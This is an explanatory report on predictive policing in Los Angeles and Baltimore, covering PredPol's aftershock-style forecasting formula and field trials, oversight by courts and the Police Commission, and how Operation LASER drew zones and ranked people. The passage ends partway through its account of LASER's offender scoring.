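# Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Baltimore: adoption, claims of neutrality and scrutiny

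## Predictive policing and the two police departments

Predictive policing is the use of statistical software to forecast where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to be involved in it, so that police can act on the forecast. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) adopted it in 2011 in two forms. PredPol, a commercial product, flagged small squares on a map for officers to patrol. Operation LASER, the department's own programme, marked out violent zones and listed people as "chronic offenders". Baltimore's police ran a trial in 2012 and in 2018 launched a larger effort around intelligence centres, district-level rooms where analysts work with cameras, gunshot alerts and crime data. Supporters said the software would reduce crime by making better use of officers' time, and presented it as objective. Los Angeles shut down LASER in 2019, after a review by the LAPD's Inspector General,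 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Baltimore renamed its rooms Baltimore City Intelligence Centers. Even the name of Baltimore's forecasting software is hard to establish, because the city produced few audits or documents like those available for Los Angeles.

### Forecasting places and forecasting people

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, published a guide for police departments in 2013 that sorts predictive policing methods into four categories. Some methods predict where and when the risk of crime is higher than usual, some predict offenders, and others predict victims. The fourth category covers software that identifies the perpetrators of past crimes by matching suspects to clues such as a partial number plate. Including this category makes the guide's definition of predictive policing broader than the usual one, because it covers ordinary detective work.

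A simpler division has become common since. In *Stuck in a Pattern*, a civil rights survey that found predictive systems in at least 20 of the 50 largest American police forces, Robinson and Koepke (2016) separated place-based tools from person-based ones. Place-based tools forecast where and when crime is likely, which RAND calls predicting crimes. PredPol did this for 500-by-500-foot squares, using a model adapted from earthquake forecasting. Person-based tools score or rank individuals by their supposed risk of committing or suffering violence, so they cover both offenders and victims, who can be hard to separate. The program behind Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, for example, ranked people by their likelihood of shooting someone or being shot, and a person's score depended partly on the records of anyone arrested alongside them. LASER had both place-based and person-based parts.

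Both kinds of forecast grew out of hot spots policing, which means sending extra patrols to places with many recent recorded crimes. It needs no forecasting software, since an analyst can plot last month's robberies and circle the clusters. The National Institute of Justice (2018), the research arm of the US Justice Department, treats forecasting as a later and more sophisticated addition to this practice, and reserves the term "predictive policing" for forecasts paired with police action.

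RAND found a near one-to-one match between conventional crime analysis and the newer statistical methods, which mostly extend or automate it. "Near-repeat" models, for example, estimate the extra risk that analysts already assume a burglary brings to the surrounding streets. "Risk terrain" software systematically looks for the kinds of landmarks around which analysts notice robberies clustering. More complicated models usually predict better, but the gains shrink as the complexity grows, and for some tasks simple rules of thumb did nearly as well. Most officers already know roughly where the crime is, so place-based software has to pick better places than an analyst with a map would, by enough to justify its price.

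A forecast's hit rate, the share of future crimes that fall inside the predicted area, can also mislead unless the size of that area is reported with it. An analyst could include every future robbery in the predicted area by marking the whole city, but that would not help officers decide where to patrol. Shrinking the area makes the forecast usable but lets more crimes fall outside it.

The usual argument for forecasting is that offenders tend to repeat what has worked before, near the same place and at a similar hour. Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped supervise the LAPD's forecasting project, said that "humans are not nearly as random as we think". RAND judged that the theory fits robbery, burglary and theft best. It is a much poorer fit for vice and for violence between people who know each other, because relationships are not confined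 to a few blocks. The software estimates the risk of an event and cannot foresee the event itself, which is why Robinson and Koepke prefer to call the practice forecasting.

RAND thought that scoring streets raised fewer civil liberties problems than scoring people. However, the US Supreme Court has relaxed the standard of suspicion that an officer needs for a stop in a "high-crime area". If a forecast counts as evidence that an area is high-crime, it could change what police may lawfully do to people there. RAND's guide left open what formally makes a place a high-crime area.

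### What police data record

Forecasting software learns from police records, which come from two sources. Some records exist because a victim reported a crime, such as a broken window at home, and would exist even if no police had patrolled nearby. Others, such as arrests for drug possession or trespassing and notes of street stops, exist only because an officer was there and chose to act. Both kinds can end up in the same departmental database. Robinson and Koepke concluded that police statistics partly reflect how police respond to a community, and so are an unreliable measure of the crime in it.

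The difference matters a great deal for forecasting, because forecasts based on victims' reports reflect where people report crime, while forecasts based on officers' own records reflect, to some degree, where officers went. If the department then sends patrols to the places the software picks, those patrols produce more records from the same places, and the software picks them again, creating a feedback loop. The RAND guide has a diagram of predictive policing as a cycle in which police collect data, analyse them, act, and collect new data on the result. The guide presents this cycle as good practice, which it can be, but it becomes a feedback loop whenever the new data depend on where the police have just been.

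The loop is not inevitable. If extra patrols deter burglars, reported burglaries fall and the forecast should move elsewhere. Using victims' reports weakens the loop considerably, but people who distrust the police call them less, and the software treats unreported crime as no crime. The recorded times of crimes can also mislead. A rush of burglaries recorded between seven and eight in the morning may only mean that shopkeepers open then and discover what happened overnight. It therefore matters a good deal which offences a department includes in its model, and vehicle theft is a safer choice than loitering.

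### Los Angeles and its overseers

The LAPD answers unusually directly to civilians. Under the city charter, its formal head is a board, the Police Commission. According to the commission's *Function and Role of the Board of Police Commissioners*, the board has five civilian members, who keep their ordinary careers while serving. The mayor appoints them and the City Council confirms them, for at most two five-year terms. They set policy, and the chief of police carries it out and runs the department day to day. The commission's Office of the Inspector General gives them information and analysis, including audits of the department. In Baltimore, "police commissioner" is the title of the chief of police.

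How well this arrangement works depends on how well the department answers its overseers. In June 2026 the Miami Herald described a commissioner's frustration at waiting for a promised review of police shootings. The council was then considering charter changes that would let it override some of the commission's decisions and give it final authority over officer discipline.

The LAPD came under federal supervision before it adopted predictive policing. Los Angeles accepted a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement with the Justice Department, after the Rampart scandal of 1999, in which investigators implicated officers of one division in beatings, evidence tampering and perjury. The city approved the decree in November 2000 and the court approved it on 15 June 2001, according to Lieutenant Horace Frank's *LAPD/DOJ Consent Decree Overview*. The decree required the LAPD to rebuild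 its use-of-force investigations, training, independent watchdog and system for tracking officer misconduct. Judge Gary Feess extended it in 2006 because the department had been slow to comply.

William Bratton, chief from 2002 to 2009, used the decree as a blueprint for remaking the department. RAND credits him and the LAPD with the idea of predictive policing, which he promoted in 2008 with Justice Department officials. In July 2009 Feess replaced the decree with a lighter transition agreement, and that November the National Institute of Justice held its first symposium on predictive policing, in Los Angeles.

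Federal oversight under that agreement, which is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Re* (2009), would have little bearing on the new tools. The agreement assigned the Inspector General detailed reviews of measures against biased policing, financial disclosure by certain officers, and a computer system called TEAMS II. Feess added the management of gang units. TEAMS II flagged officers whose complaints, uses of force or vehicle pursuits were far above their peers' average, so that supervisors could step in early. The LAPD was thus already using statistics to identify risky individuals among its own officers before it began ranking residents. Forecasting software was not among the subjects for review, though PredPol and LASER both began while the agreement was in force.

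Feess ended the court's remaining authority in May 2013. Hector Villagra of the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California said the decree had largely done its job, but warned of "persistent racial disparities in policing" (*Federal judge lifts LAPD consent decree*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). For the rest of the years in which the department used forecasting, its only standing supervision was local.

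### Baltimore and the federal court

Baltimore's police department had about 2,600 sworn officers in 2016, compared with roughly 10,000 in Los Angeles. The mayor appoints the police commissioner with the City Council's approval, although Maryland law long treated the department as a state agency. A federal judge has been the department's most powerful overseer since 2017.

The U.S. Department of Justice opened a civil rights investigation of Baltimore's police on 8 May 2015, weeks after Freddie Gray's death in police custody and the unrest that followed. Its report, *Investigation of the Baltimore City Police Department* (August 2016), found that officers made stops, searches and arrests without legal grounds, used excessive force, and retaliated against people for constitutionally protected speech. It also found that the police department's enforcement strategies produced severe and unjustified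 racial disparities. Investigators traced much of this to "zero tolerance", a strategy from the late 1990s onwards that rewarded large numbers of stops and arrests for minor offences. In 2005, Baltimore's police made more than 108,000 arrests in a city of a little over 600,000 people.

Several of the figures would affect a forecast based on this department's records. Officers recorded over 300,000 pedestrian stops between January 2010 and May 2015, and the true number was probably several times higher. About 44 percent of the recorded stops took place in two small, mostly Black districts with 11 percent of the population, around six times as many stops per resident as in the rest of the city. Only 3.7 percent of stops led to a citation or an arrest. Some of the concentration may reflect where violence was worst, but that explains the search results less well. Officers searched Black people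 more often than white people during stops, yet searches of white people turned up contraband twice as often in vehicle stops and 50 percent more often in pedestrian stops.

Drug possession is the clearest case. Black residents used drugs at rates similar to, or slightly above, those of other groups, but officers arrested them for possession at five times the rate of others. A map of possession arrests in Baltimore was therefore a poor guide to where people possessed drugs. Investigators also wrote that racial disparities were widest for offences that leave most to an officer's discretion, but their figures only partly support this. Black people were 63 percent of residents and accounted for 86 percent of all criminal charges. They made up 91 percent of people charged only with trespassing or "failure to obey", but 84 percent of those arrested for disorderly conduct.

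The investigators' findings establish the state of the records available for forecasting and describe a department ill equipped to check them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Baltimore's police had done almost no analysis of their own data for signs of discrimination, kept much of it in systems unfit for tracking, and lacked in-car computers. The intelligence centres came less than two years later. The investigators did not test software, and the public record does not make clear which data Baltimore later gave its forecasting tools.

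The city and the Justice Department then negotiated a consent decree covering these failings, including the grounds for stops and arrests, the use of force, training and supervision. The decree also has a section on technology, which includes a duty to tell the public about new equipment. The court approved it on 7 April 2017, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Police Department of Baltimore City*. To end the decree, the city must reach "full and effective compliance" and maintain it for one year in areas such as technology and two years in areas such as stops, searches and arrests. Judge James Bredar meets the parties and an independent monitor every month, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland holds public hearings each quarter.

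Progress has come section by section. The Baltimore Police Department announced in *Baltimore Police Found in Full and Effective Compliance* (2026) that it had met the technology requirements in January 2026, which started the one-year period. By April, Bredar had released it from three other sections, the mayor's office wrote in the AFRO. Mann (2026) reported in *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree* that in October the judge praised the department again but kept it under supervision until it deals with its shortage of officers and overhauls its disciplinary system.

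### Timeline, 2009 to 2026

| Date | Los Angeles | Baltimore |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | Transition agreement replaces consent decree | |
| November 2009 | First predictive policing symposium | |
| 2011 | PredPol trials and Operation LASER begin | |
| 2012 | | Forecasting trial |
| May 2013 | Federal oversight ends | |
| May 2015 | | Justice Department opens investigation |
| August 2016 | | Justice Department publishes findings |
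| April 2017 | | Court approves consent decree |
| 2018 | | Intelligence centres launch |
| 2019 | Inspector General's review; LASER ends | |
| 2020 | LAPD drops PredPol | |
| 2021 | PredPol becomes Geolitica | |
| January 2026 | | Police meet decree's technology requirements |
| April 2026 | | Three decree sections end |
| June 2026 | Council considers power over Police Commission | |
| October 2026 | | Judge keeps decree in force |

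## How Los Angeles adopted PredPol and how it chose its boxes

PredPol began as university research into the mathematics of crime, and the LAPD joined as a partner in an experiment before there was a product to buy. Jeff Brantingham, the UCLA anthropologist on the project, had mainly studied human evolution and foraging. He told UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2013), that the method used formulas similar to those for chemical reactions and earthquake aftershocks. George Mohler, a mathematician at Santa Clara University, built the program. They worked with two other mathematicians, Andrea Bertozzi and Martin Short, and a criminologist, George Tita. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, the team developed its formula before taking it to the police.

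### From the university to Foothill

Sean Malinowski, the officer who ran the first trial, told the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that the LAPD came across predictive policing in an academic article in 2008 and decided to try it. Chief Bratton, for whom Malinowski had worked as executive officer, began promoting the idea the same year. Malinowski held a doctorate in public administration and, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *EBP Hall of Fame*, had coordinated the federal grant for Operation LASER since 2009, so he worked on both of the LAPD's forecasting programmes. When the Los Angeles Times published *Stopping crime before it starts* in 2010, he was a lieutenant in charge of the crime analysis unit and the forecasting research was still academic. By the time of the trial he was the captain commanding patrols in Foothill, one of the 21 districts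 that the LAPD calls areas or divisions.

The National Institute of Justice, a federal agency, gave the LAPD $3 million in 2010 to develop "intelligence-led policing", including crime prediction, according to Truthout's *Predictive Policing From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley*. The department then made a research agreement with Brantingham to test his team's algorithms on property crime in Foothill. The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a nonprofit that channels private donations to the department, also took part.

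Foothill was the LAPD's first field use of the software, but police in Santa Cruz had used it earlier. *Cops on the trail of crimes that haven't happened* (Fellet, 2011) reported in October 2011 that they had recently started testing Mohler's program on their patrols. The LAPD's slide presentation *The Los Angeles Predictive Policing Experiment* (2013) called the Santa Cruz results promising but noted that police there had previously done only very basic crime analysis and had made no controlled comparison. Any improvement might have come from doing some analysis where there had been almost none.

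The LAPD therefore set up its own randomised trial. Training began on 19 October 2011 and the patrols in early November. Each day a random draw decided whether Foothill's officers would get boxes chosen by the software or by a crime analyst. The two kinds of map looked identical, and nobody told the officers which they had.

The department planned to expand before it had full results. The slides contain results from only the first five weeks, which the LAPD labelled "soft numbers", but they already list "Roll out plans". The trial in North Hollywood started on 31 March 2012, four weeks before the one in Foothill ended. The dates and sizes below come from *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, an account of all three trials by the researchers, Mohler, Short and colleagues.

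| Area | Trial | Size | Share of land inside boxes at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 7 November 2011 to 27 April 2012 | 119 sq km | 0.38% |
| North Hollywood | 31 March to 14 September 2012 | 65 sq km | 0.69% |
| Southwest | 16 May 2012 to 10 January 2013 | 34 sq km | 1.32% |

### The company, the patent and the price

Brantingham and Mohler, who had built the software, founded PredPol to sell it while these trials were still running. The company, later renamed Geolitica, gives 2012 as its founding year. Short, Bertozzi and Tita joined its board of advisers. The paper on the trials, which is the main evidence for PredPol, has seven authors, and these five disclosed their ties to the company at the end of it. The other two, Malinowski and an officer of Kent Police in Britain, worked for forces that tested the software. These ties are a good reason to want an independent test,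 though they don't make the results wrong.

The campaign website Architecture of Surveillance's *Predpol* adds that UCLA put money into the company early on as its "lead investor".

Mohler filed the first patent application, a provisional one, on 8 September 2011, two months before patrols began in Foothill. Two of the resulting patents date from 2017 and 2022. Mohler is the only inventor on the 2022 patent, PredPol's *Event forecasting system*, although Malinowski co-wrote the paper on the trials. The patent carries a notice that the US government may have certain rights in the invention, because the National Science Foundation and military research offices paid for parts of the work.

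The legal claims in these patents mostly cover the report that officers see. The first claim of the 2017 patent, also titled *Event forecasting system*, covers a computer that takes a record of past crimes and displays a map with outlined high-risk regions, a time window, and the probability of at least one type of crime in each region. The aftershock mathematics appears mainly in the description, and seismologists were already using much of it. The 2022 claims replace "crime" with "event", and the description lists roadside bombs, terrorism and traffic accidents as other possible uses.

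The LAPD was getting PredPol free in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The department also paid for a PredPol dashboard on Palantir, the data platform it used to search and map its records, but the review notes that this cost was included in the larger Palantir contract. The Inspector General gave no contract price for PredPol and mentioned no earlier payment.

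PredPol also used Los Angeles to promote itself. According to Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013), the company sent dozens of forces news articles about its success there, which implied that the LAPD had bought the software. Techdirt also reported that police departments that signed up had to refer PredPol to other forces and appear at press conferences endorsing it. Techdirt is openly hostile to the company, but the Inspector General's finding makes its complaint about the implied purchase more plausible. Giving a free licence to one of the country's best-known police departments was probably an inexpensive way for PredPol to advertise.

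Free software also lets the LAPD avoid asking the city for money. The same review covered ELUCD, a company that surveys residents about their trust in the police. The LAPD requested $500,000 for ELUCD in its proposed 2018-19 budget, but the request failed. The department didn't have to make such a request for PredPol in 2019, so nobody outside it had to decide whether the software was worth paying for.

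### The spread through the department, and who approved it

After the three trials, PredPol spread to the whole department, though it is unclear what year it reached the last area. Campaigners obtained an April 2016 PredPol report for Central Division, and by March 2019 the Inspector General described the software as available everywhere in the city.

The LAPD approved PredPol internally. Chief Charlie Beck's name is on the slides that set out the Foothill experiment, and the department made the research agreement with Brantingham. Once the software was in place, area commanders had a good deal of freedom in how they used it. LAPD officials told the Inspector General's office that they had offered PredPol and LASER to the areas as parts of a toolkit, and that many areas had adapted the tools to their own needs.

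The LAPD's slides, the researchers' paper and the Inspector General's history of PredPol contain no record of a Police Commission vote or a public hearing before patrols began in 2011, or before the software spread to other areas. The commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing in July 2018. It ordered the Inspector General's review that August, after a request from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* (2019). The review recommended that the department consider seeking the views of residents and the commission before starting any new data-driven strategy, which suggests that it had not been doing so.

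The commission voted on PredPol on 15 October 2019, eight years after the first patrols. A week later the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2019) demanded that the commissioners annul the vote, which it believed had legitimised the software.

Information about the programme was also hard to get. In July 2020 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition asked for Brantingham's emails with police officials, and it sued when the LAPD refused to hand them over, according to its announcement, *Stop LAPD Spying Sues LAPD for Communications with Widely Condemned UCLA Professor* (2021). By then PredPol's forecasts were accessible online, apparently by accident. Journalists writing for The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, found a page on the LAPD's public website with links to PredPol's reports, which led to an unsecured online store of tens of thousands of the company's documents from dozens of police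 forces. The Los Angeles forecasts the journalists analysed run from February 2018 to April 2020.

### What went into the forecast

PredPol based its forecasts on the type, place and time of past crimes. It did not use the names of suspects or victims. The LAPD stressed that it also left out arrests, and gave this as a reason to think the forecasts were free of bias. But the records included both crimes that residents had reported and crimes that officers had discovered themselves, according to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's database of programme evaluations.

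During the trials, a program on the LAPD's records server encrypted new crime reports and sent them to PredPol's servers once an hour. The servers converted each street address to map coordinates and matched them to a grid of square boxes, each 150 metres (about 500 feet) on a side. Foothill had around 5,300 boxes. Each covered about 250,000 square feet, roughly a city block, though the Inspector General and the Daily Bruin both described them as 500-square-foot areas.

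In the trials, the LAPD forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which together made up 55 percent of reported crime in Los Angeles. By 2019 the department used PredPol only for vehicle theft and for burglary or theft from a vehicle, and no longer for burglaries of homes and shops. Neither list includes violent crime, and no account of the Los Angeles programme gives a date when the LAPD added it. The confusion over violent crime probably arose because PredPol could forecast more offences than the LAPD used it for. Upturn, a research group that studies technology and civil rights, lists robbery, assault, battery and drug crime among them. The LAPD used another programme, LASER, for gun and gang violence.

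### The formula

The researchers call their model an epidemic-type aftershock sequence, or ETAS. It is a self-exciting model, a type seismologists use because a large earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while. Burglary behaves similarly, since burglars often return to places they know. Some crimes therefore resemble main shocks and happen because of lasting features of a place, while others resemble aftershocks of earlier crimes.

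For each box, the software computed an expected number of crimes per day:

**expected rate = μ + the sum over past crimes in the box of θω·exp(−ω × days since the crime)**

The first term, μ (mu), is the box's background rate, the number of crimes expected there per day when none has happened recently. Each past crime in the box adds a boost that starts at θω (theta times omega) and fades at a rate set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and it has to stay below one, or the chain of crimes would not die out by itself. Each box has its own μ, but all boxes share the same θ and ω.

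In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, about seven a year, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. Each burglary adds 0.03 to the expected daily rate, and this increase halves about every seven days. If there were burglaries yesterday and five days ago, yesterday's still adds 0.03 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027, and the older one adds 0.03 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.018. Adding the background rate gives a total of about 0.065 a day, more than three times the usual level.

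A busier box might have a background rate of 0.05, about 18 burglaries a year, and no recent crime. Its rate is then 0.05, so it ranks below the first box even though it has far more burglaries over the year. But if no more crimes occur in either box, the first box's rate falls to 0.0504 after four days and to about 0.048 after five, and the busier box overtakes it.

Both invented boxes have unusually high crime. Foothill recorded 693 target crimes on the 124 days counted in its trial, fewer than six a day across about 5,300 boxes. At that rate, an average box would have one about every two and a half years.

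### Fitting the numbers and ranking the boxes

The software, not LAPD staff, set the values of μ, θ and ω. It re-estimated them at four o'clock every morning from the previous 365 days of crime, using a standard statistical method called expectation-maximisation. Crime reports do not record whether a crime was a background event or an aftershock of an earlier one, so the method starts from a guess at the three values and uses it to calculate, for every crime, the probability that it was a background event and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it.

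If a burglar strikes the first invented box again today, there is about a 31 percent chance that the new burglary is unrelated to the other two, because the background accounts for 0.02 of the expected rate of 0.065. There is about a 42 percent chance that yesterday's burglary triggered it, and the remaining probability is the chance that the older one did. The software calculates these probabilities for every crime in the data, then uses them to revise θ, ω and μ. The new θ is the estimated share of all crimes that were triggered, the new ω comes from the typical gap between a triggered crime and the one that triggered it, and the new μ for each box is its number of background crimes divided by the number of days. The software repeats both steps until the values settle.

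With θ set to zero, the formula ranks boxes by how many crimes each had in the past year, as an ordinary long-term hot spot map does. Without μ, it is close to the near-repeat maps that analysts already used, which follow only recent crimes. PredPol combined these methods and estimated the balance between them from data. This is useful because an analyst would find it hard to judge for how many days a recent burglary should outweigh a high count over the past year, but it is a modest improvement on existing practice.

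Once it had a rate for every box, the software ranked the boxes for each shift and mapped the top 20. The researchers had already chosen the box size and how much past crime data to use. They set the boxes at 150 metres because that was the size of a city block in Foothill, and kept that size for the other areas. Smaller boxes might have fitted the crime data better, but officers would have found many tiny targets harder to patrol. Mohler and colleagues wrote that they chose the 365-day data window "subjectively". If the Inspector General's 2019 review is right, the window later grew to ten years.

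PredPol's boxes moved little from day to day, although the company presented its forecasts as a way to keep up with hot spots that form and vanish quickly. In Southwest, 97 percent of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, 75 percent after fifteen days and 62 percent after thirty, so patrols sent by PredPol went back to much the same blocks for weeks. Only 27 percent of the human analyst's boxes were in the same place a day later, and 3 percent after a month, because the LAPD's analysts tended to put boxes wherever crime had just happened. The stability of the software's boxes suggests that background rates mostly determined its choices and that aftershocks changed only a few of them.

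The formula has no term for patrols, so the software treats a box where officers have scared off a burglar the same as one that has become safer for another reason. Mohler and colleagues suggested adding the times and places of patrols to later models, to "close the feedback loop" between officers, offenders and the algorithm.

### A shift in the box

In North Hollywood and Southwest, the software generated boxes at five in the morning for two shifts, from six to six. Foothill had one set of boxes for 24 hours, starting at four in the afternoon. Before each shift, a patrol commander logged on to a website, printed the report and handed it out at roll call. The report had a map of the boxes and a list of the nearest cross streets. One box in the LAPD's slides is on Carl Street between Borden and Chivers Avenues.

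Officers had orders to "get in the box" whenever they had time between radio calls. Commanders did not require any particular tactic there, so one team might talk to shopkeepers and another might stop drivers. Malinowski told the government technology publication MeriTalk that officers should "use their knowledge, skills, and experience to determine what should be done". The company's patent is more specific, recommending up to fifteen minutes in a high-risk area every two hours, visits to residents and business owners, and attention to "impact players", the few people whom police blame for a large share of local crime. It also recommends broken-windows policing, which means enforcing the law against minor offences in the hope of preventing serious ones.

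In the trials, the LAPD's forecasts used only burglary and vehicle crime, so arrests for minor offences would not have affected them. This made the feedback loop weaker than it would be in a department that forecast drug offences. Patrols could still affect the forecasts by finding a stolen car or a broken shop door that no one had reported. The extra policing affected the people whom officers stopped in the boxes, whether or not it changed the forecasts.

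Some officers needed persuading. One LAPD slide is headed "Get Creative… Securing Buy-In from Patrol". In Santa Clara Magazine's *To catch a thief*, Sergeant Frank Albarran, a 16-year veteran, said "I don't know why we're here" when he and a reporter rode to a box on a residential street in North Hollywood with nobody in sight.

Even when the forecast is good, an officer should expect to see no crime in a box. At a rate of 0.065 burglaries a day, the chance of one in a 12-hour shift is about 3 percent. In Foothill, on the 62 days when officers patrolled the software's choices, 22 target crimes took place inside the boxes, one for every 56 boxes on the daily maps. The officers' presence may have prevented a few others, but a patrol could visit boxes for weeks without seeing a crime, and an officer judging by experience would reasonably conclude that the software did not work. Officers' enthusiasm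 varied widely, and during the Southwest trial some patrol units spent nearly 10,000 minutes in boxes while others spent fewer than 1,000.

### How the LAPD measured dosage

The LAPD needed to know how long officers spent in the boxes, because a forecast can reduce crime only if officers act on it. During the trials, officers logged this time, called the dosage, by entering a code on their car's computer when they arrived in a box and another when they left. The average visit lasted about 20 minutes.

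In the first five weeks in Foothill, officers spent an average of 35 hours a week in the boxes, or about 15 minutes per box per day. The weekly total rose to 72 hours in the third week and fell to 18 in the fourth. The LAPD's chart carries the label "Occupy LA", so the total presumably fell because the protest camp outside City Hall was taking up officers' time. Over all three trials, the average was 31 minutes per box per day, roughly double the early figure in Foothill.

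By 2019 the department had three ways of measuring dosage, the time officers spent in the boxes. PredPol's software calculated it from the location devices in police cars. The Palantir dashboard, which the LAPD mainly relied on, was supposed to combine car locations with status codes from officers. Officers could also enter their status in the dispatch system, as they had in the trials, but if they forgot to log out, the system kept adding time after they left.

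Palantir and PredPol recorded very different numbers of hours. In Devonshire, Palantir recorded 3,877 hours for the year and PredPol recorded 901, while in Harbor, Palantir recorded 9 and PredPol recorded 373. Palantir's total for the city rose by 41 percent between 2017 and 2018, to 28,264 hours, but given these differences, some or all of the increase could have come from changes in how officers logged their time.

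The Inspector General's staff looked at PredPol's automatic records for January 2019 in more detail. Police cars visited 1,359 boxes 24,247 times and spent about 1,293 hours there, a little over three minutes a visit. More than half of the visits lasted 30 seconds or less, and about 74 percent lasted less than a minute, so in most cases officers were probably just driving through. About a third of the boxes had three visits or fewer in the whole month. The comparison with the 20-minute stops of the trials is imperfect, because the automatic system counted every car that passed through, while officers in the trials logged only deliberate stops. Still, the total comes to less than an hour per box for the month, compared with half an hour per box per day in the trials. The review's figures for individual boxes do not separate the days when a box was on the list from the days when it was not,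 but the gap is very wide. The LAPD does not seem to have been patrolling the boxes in 2019 in the way that produced the researchers' results.

Some of even these low figures were inflated. The box with the most visits, 458 in the month, contained an LAPD building, as did another with 189, and the system counted cars coming and going from work as patrols. It also recorded five visits of more than ten hours each, but the Inspector General's staff checked the units' logs and found that the officers had been answering calls elsewhere, mostly some distance from the box. The staff could not explain why the system had counted the time.

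## Operation LASER: how Los Angeles ranked zones and people

Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) was the LAPD's programme against gun and gang violence. It relied on analysts to pick both the zones and the people, whereas PredPol's software chose the boxes.

### The grant and the Newton pilot

The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, funded LASER through its Smart Policing Initiative, which paid ten police forces to try new ways of targeting places and offenders. Each force had to choose a research partner. The LAPD chose Justice & Security Strategies (JSS), a consulting firm headed by the criminologist Craig Uchida, which helped design the programme and later evaluated it. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, the bureau gave the department $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014, and about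 $413,000 of the total went to JSS.

The partners started in September 2011 in Newton, an area of nine square miles and about 150,000 people. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, by JSS and LAPD staff, they chose Newton because it had the third-highest number of gun crimes among the 21 areas in 2011, 44 active gangs by police count, and a recently promoted captain who was open to using data.

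"Extraction" meant removing offenders. The designers compared LASER to laser surgery, saying police would remove violent people from a neighbourhood as a doctor removes a tumour, with little harm to those around them. They promised to do this without task forces or saturation patrols.

*Smart Policing in Los Angeles* (Gamero and Swatt, 2013), a set of slides by an LAPD officer and a JSS statistician, listed four more areas that would get the programme. It was to target property crime in two of them, Foothill and Wilshire, so the focus on guns was already weakening. The expansion began only in 2015, when Chief Beck put LASER into the department's strategic plan, according to the police news site Police1. By 2018 the programme had reached 16 areas, and the LAPD planned to add the other five in 2019.

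### Drawing a zone

To find Newton's zones, analysts mapped records from 2006 to 2011 of crimes and arrests that involved a firearm, and of calls to the police whose descriptions included "gun" or "shot". Four of the five zones were narrow strips along business streets: Broadway, Main, Avalon and Central Avenues. The fifth kept the boundary of an area that the city had singled out for anti-gang work 16 years earlier, in 1995.

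Analysts in other areas later followed a standard method. They used a heat map of violent and gun-related crime, coloured from white for an isolated incident to scarlet for a large cluster. They drew a box over the densest part, favouring busy commercial streets, and the area's commanding officer could accept, reject or resize it. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) pointed out that analysts, rather than computers, worked out where to send more officers.

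LASER's zones were hot spots policing with better maps. The method had no formula like PredPol's, and its only forecast was that gun crime would stay where it had been. A zone was meant to last at least nine months. After nine to twelve months, the police area could keep the zone if crime there was still high or replace it if crime had fallen. In December 2018 the LAPD had 40 zones in 14 areas, from one each in Rampart and Pacific to five in Southwest.

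### What officers did there

Officers were supposed to spend time in the zones between radio calls, at the hours when crimes had tended to happen. In Newton's first year they logged an average of almost eight extra hours a day across the five zones. The citywide total for 2018 was 138,498 hours, but just over half came from empty parked cars, many of them at police buildings inside zones. Excluding those cars, police cars spent about 4.6 hours a day in each zone. Much of that time was spent answering calls, while stops and patrols that officers started themselves took up roughly half an hour per zone per day.

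Within a zone, experienced officers and detectives picked out "anchor points", places they believed were connected to nearby crimes. They relied on their own knowledge of the area and used no scoring. Their choices included liquor stores, supermarkets, parks, Metro stations, homeless encampments and an apartment. The department's suggested responses included eviction, nuisance action against the property, new licence conditions for a business, and changes to the site's layout.

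The LAPD's database mostly records milder measures. Of 766 entries about anchor points, 39 percent involved directed patrols, 35 percent foot patrols, 14 percent a conversation with a manager or owner, and 11 percent an arrest. The Inspector General's staff found almost no evidence of evictions.

Other police records, which the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition obtained and shared with The Guardian, give a harsher picture of one anchor point, the corner of Crenshaw Boulevard and Slauson Avenue, where the rapper Nipsey Hussle had a clothing shop. In one week of June 2017, just after the shop opened, officers recorded 58 stops on the corner and the surrounding blocks and made seven arrests. In the next week's mission, they stopped 103 people and arrested three while looking for a robbery suspect described only as a Black male aged 16 to 18.

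The city also pressed Hussle's landlord to evict him, though it is unclear whether LASER data contributed. The two sets of records may be consistent, because a single database entry for "directed patrol" could cover dozens of stops. But about 160 stops for ten arrests is hard to reconcile with the promise of surgical precision.

### From interview card to bulletin

The ranking of people began with a small team in each area, the Crime Intelligence Detail. Newton's had two officers and a civilian analyst at first. Every day they read arrest and crime reports, traffic citations, release forms and field interview cards. Officers fill in a field interview card after talking to someone on the street, whether or not they make an arrest. The card has spaces for the person's name, address, appearance, vehicle and gang affiliation, and the back has space for the names of anyone who was with them.

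When a name caught an analyst's attention, the analyst did a "work-up", searching the person's history and adding up points. Analysts therefore scored only people they had picked out from those police had already noticed. The 12 people with the most points went on the area's list of "chronic offenders", with five to ten others as back-ups. Because the list had a fixed length, a person's place on it depended on who else lived in or passed through the area, so someone in a quiet area could make the top 12 with a fairly low score.

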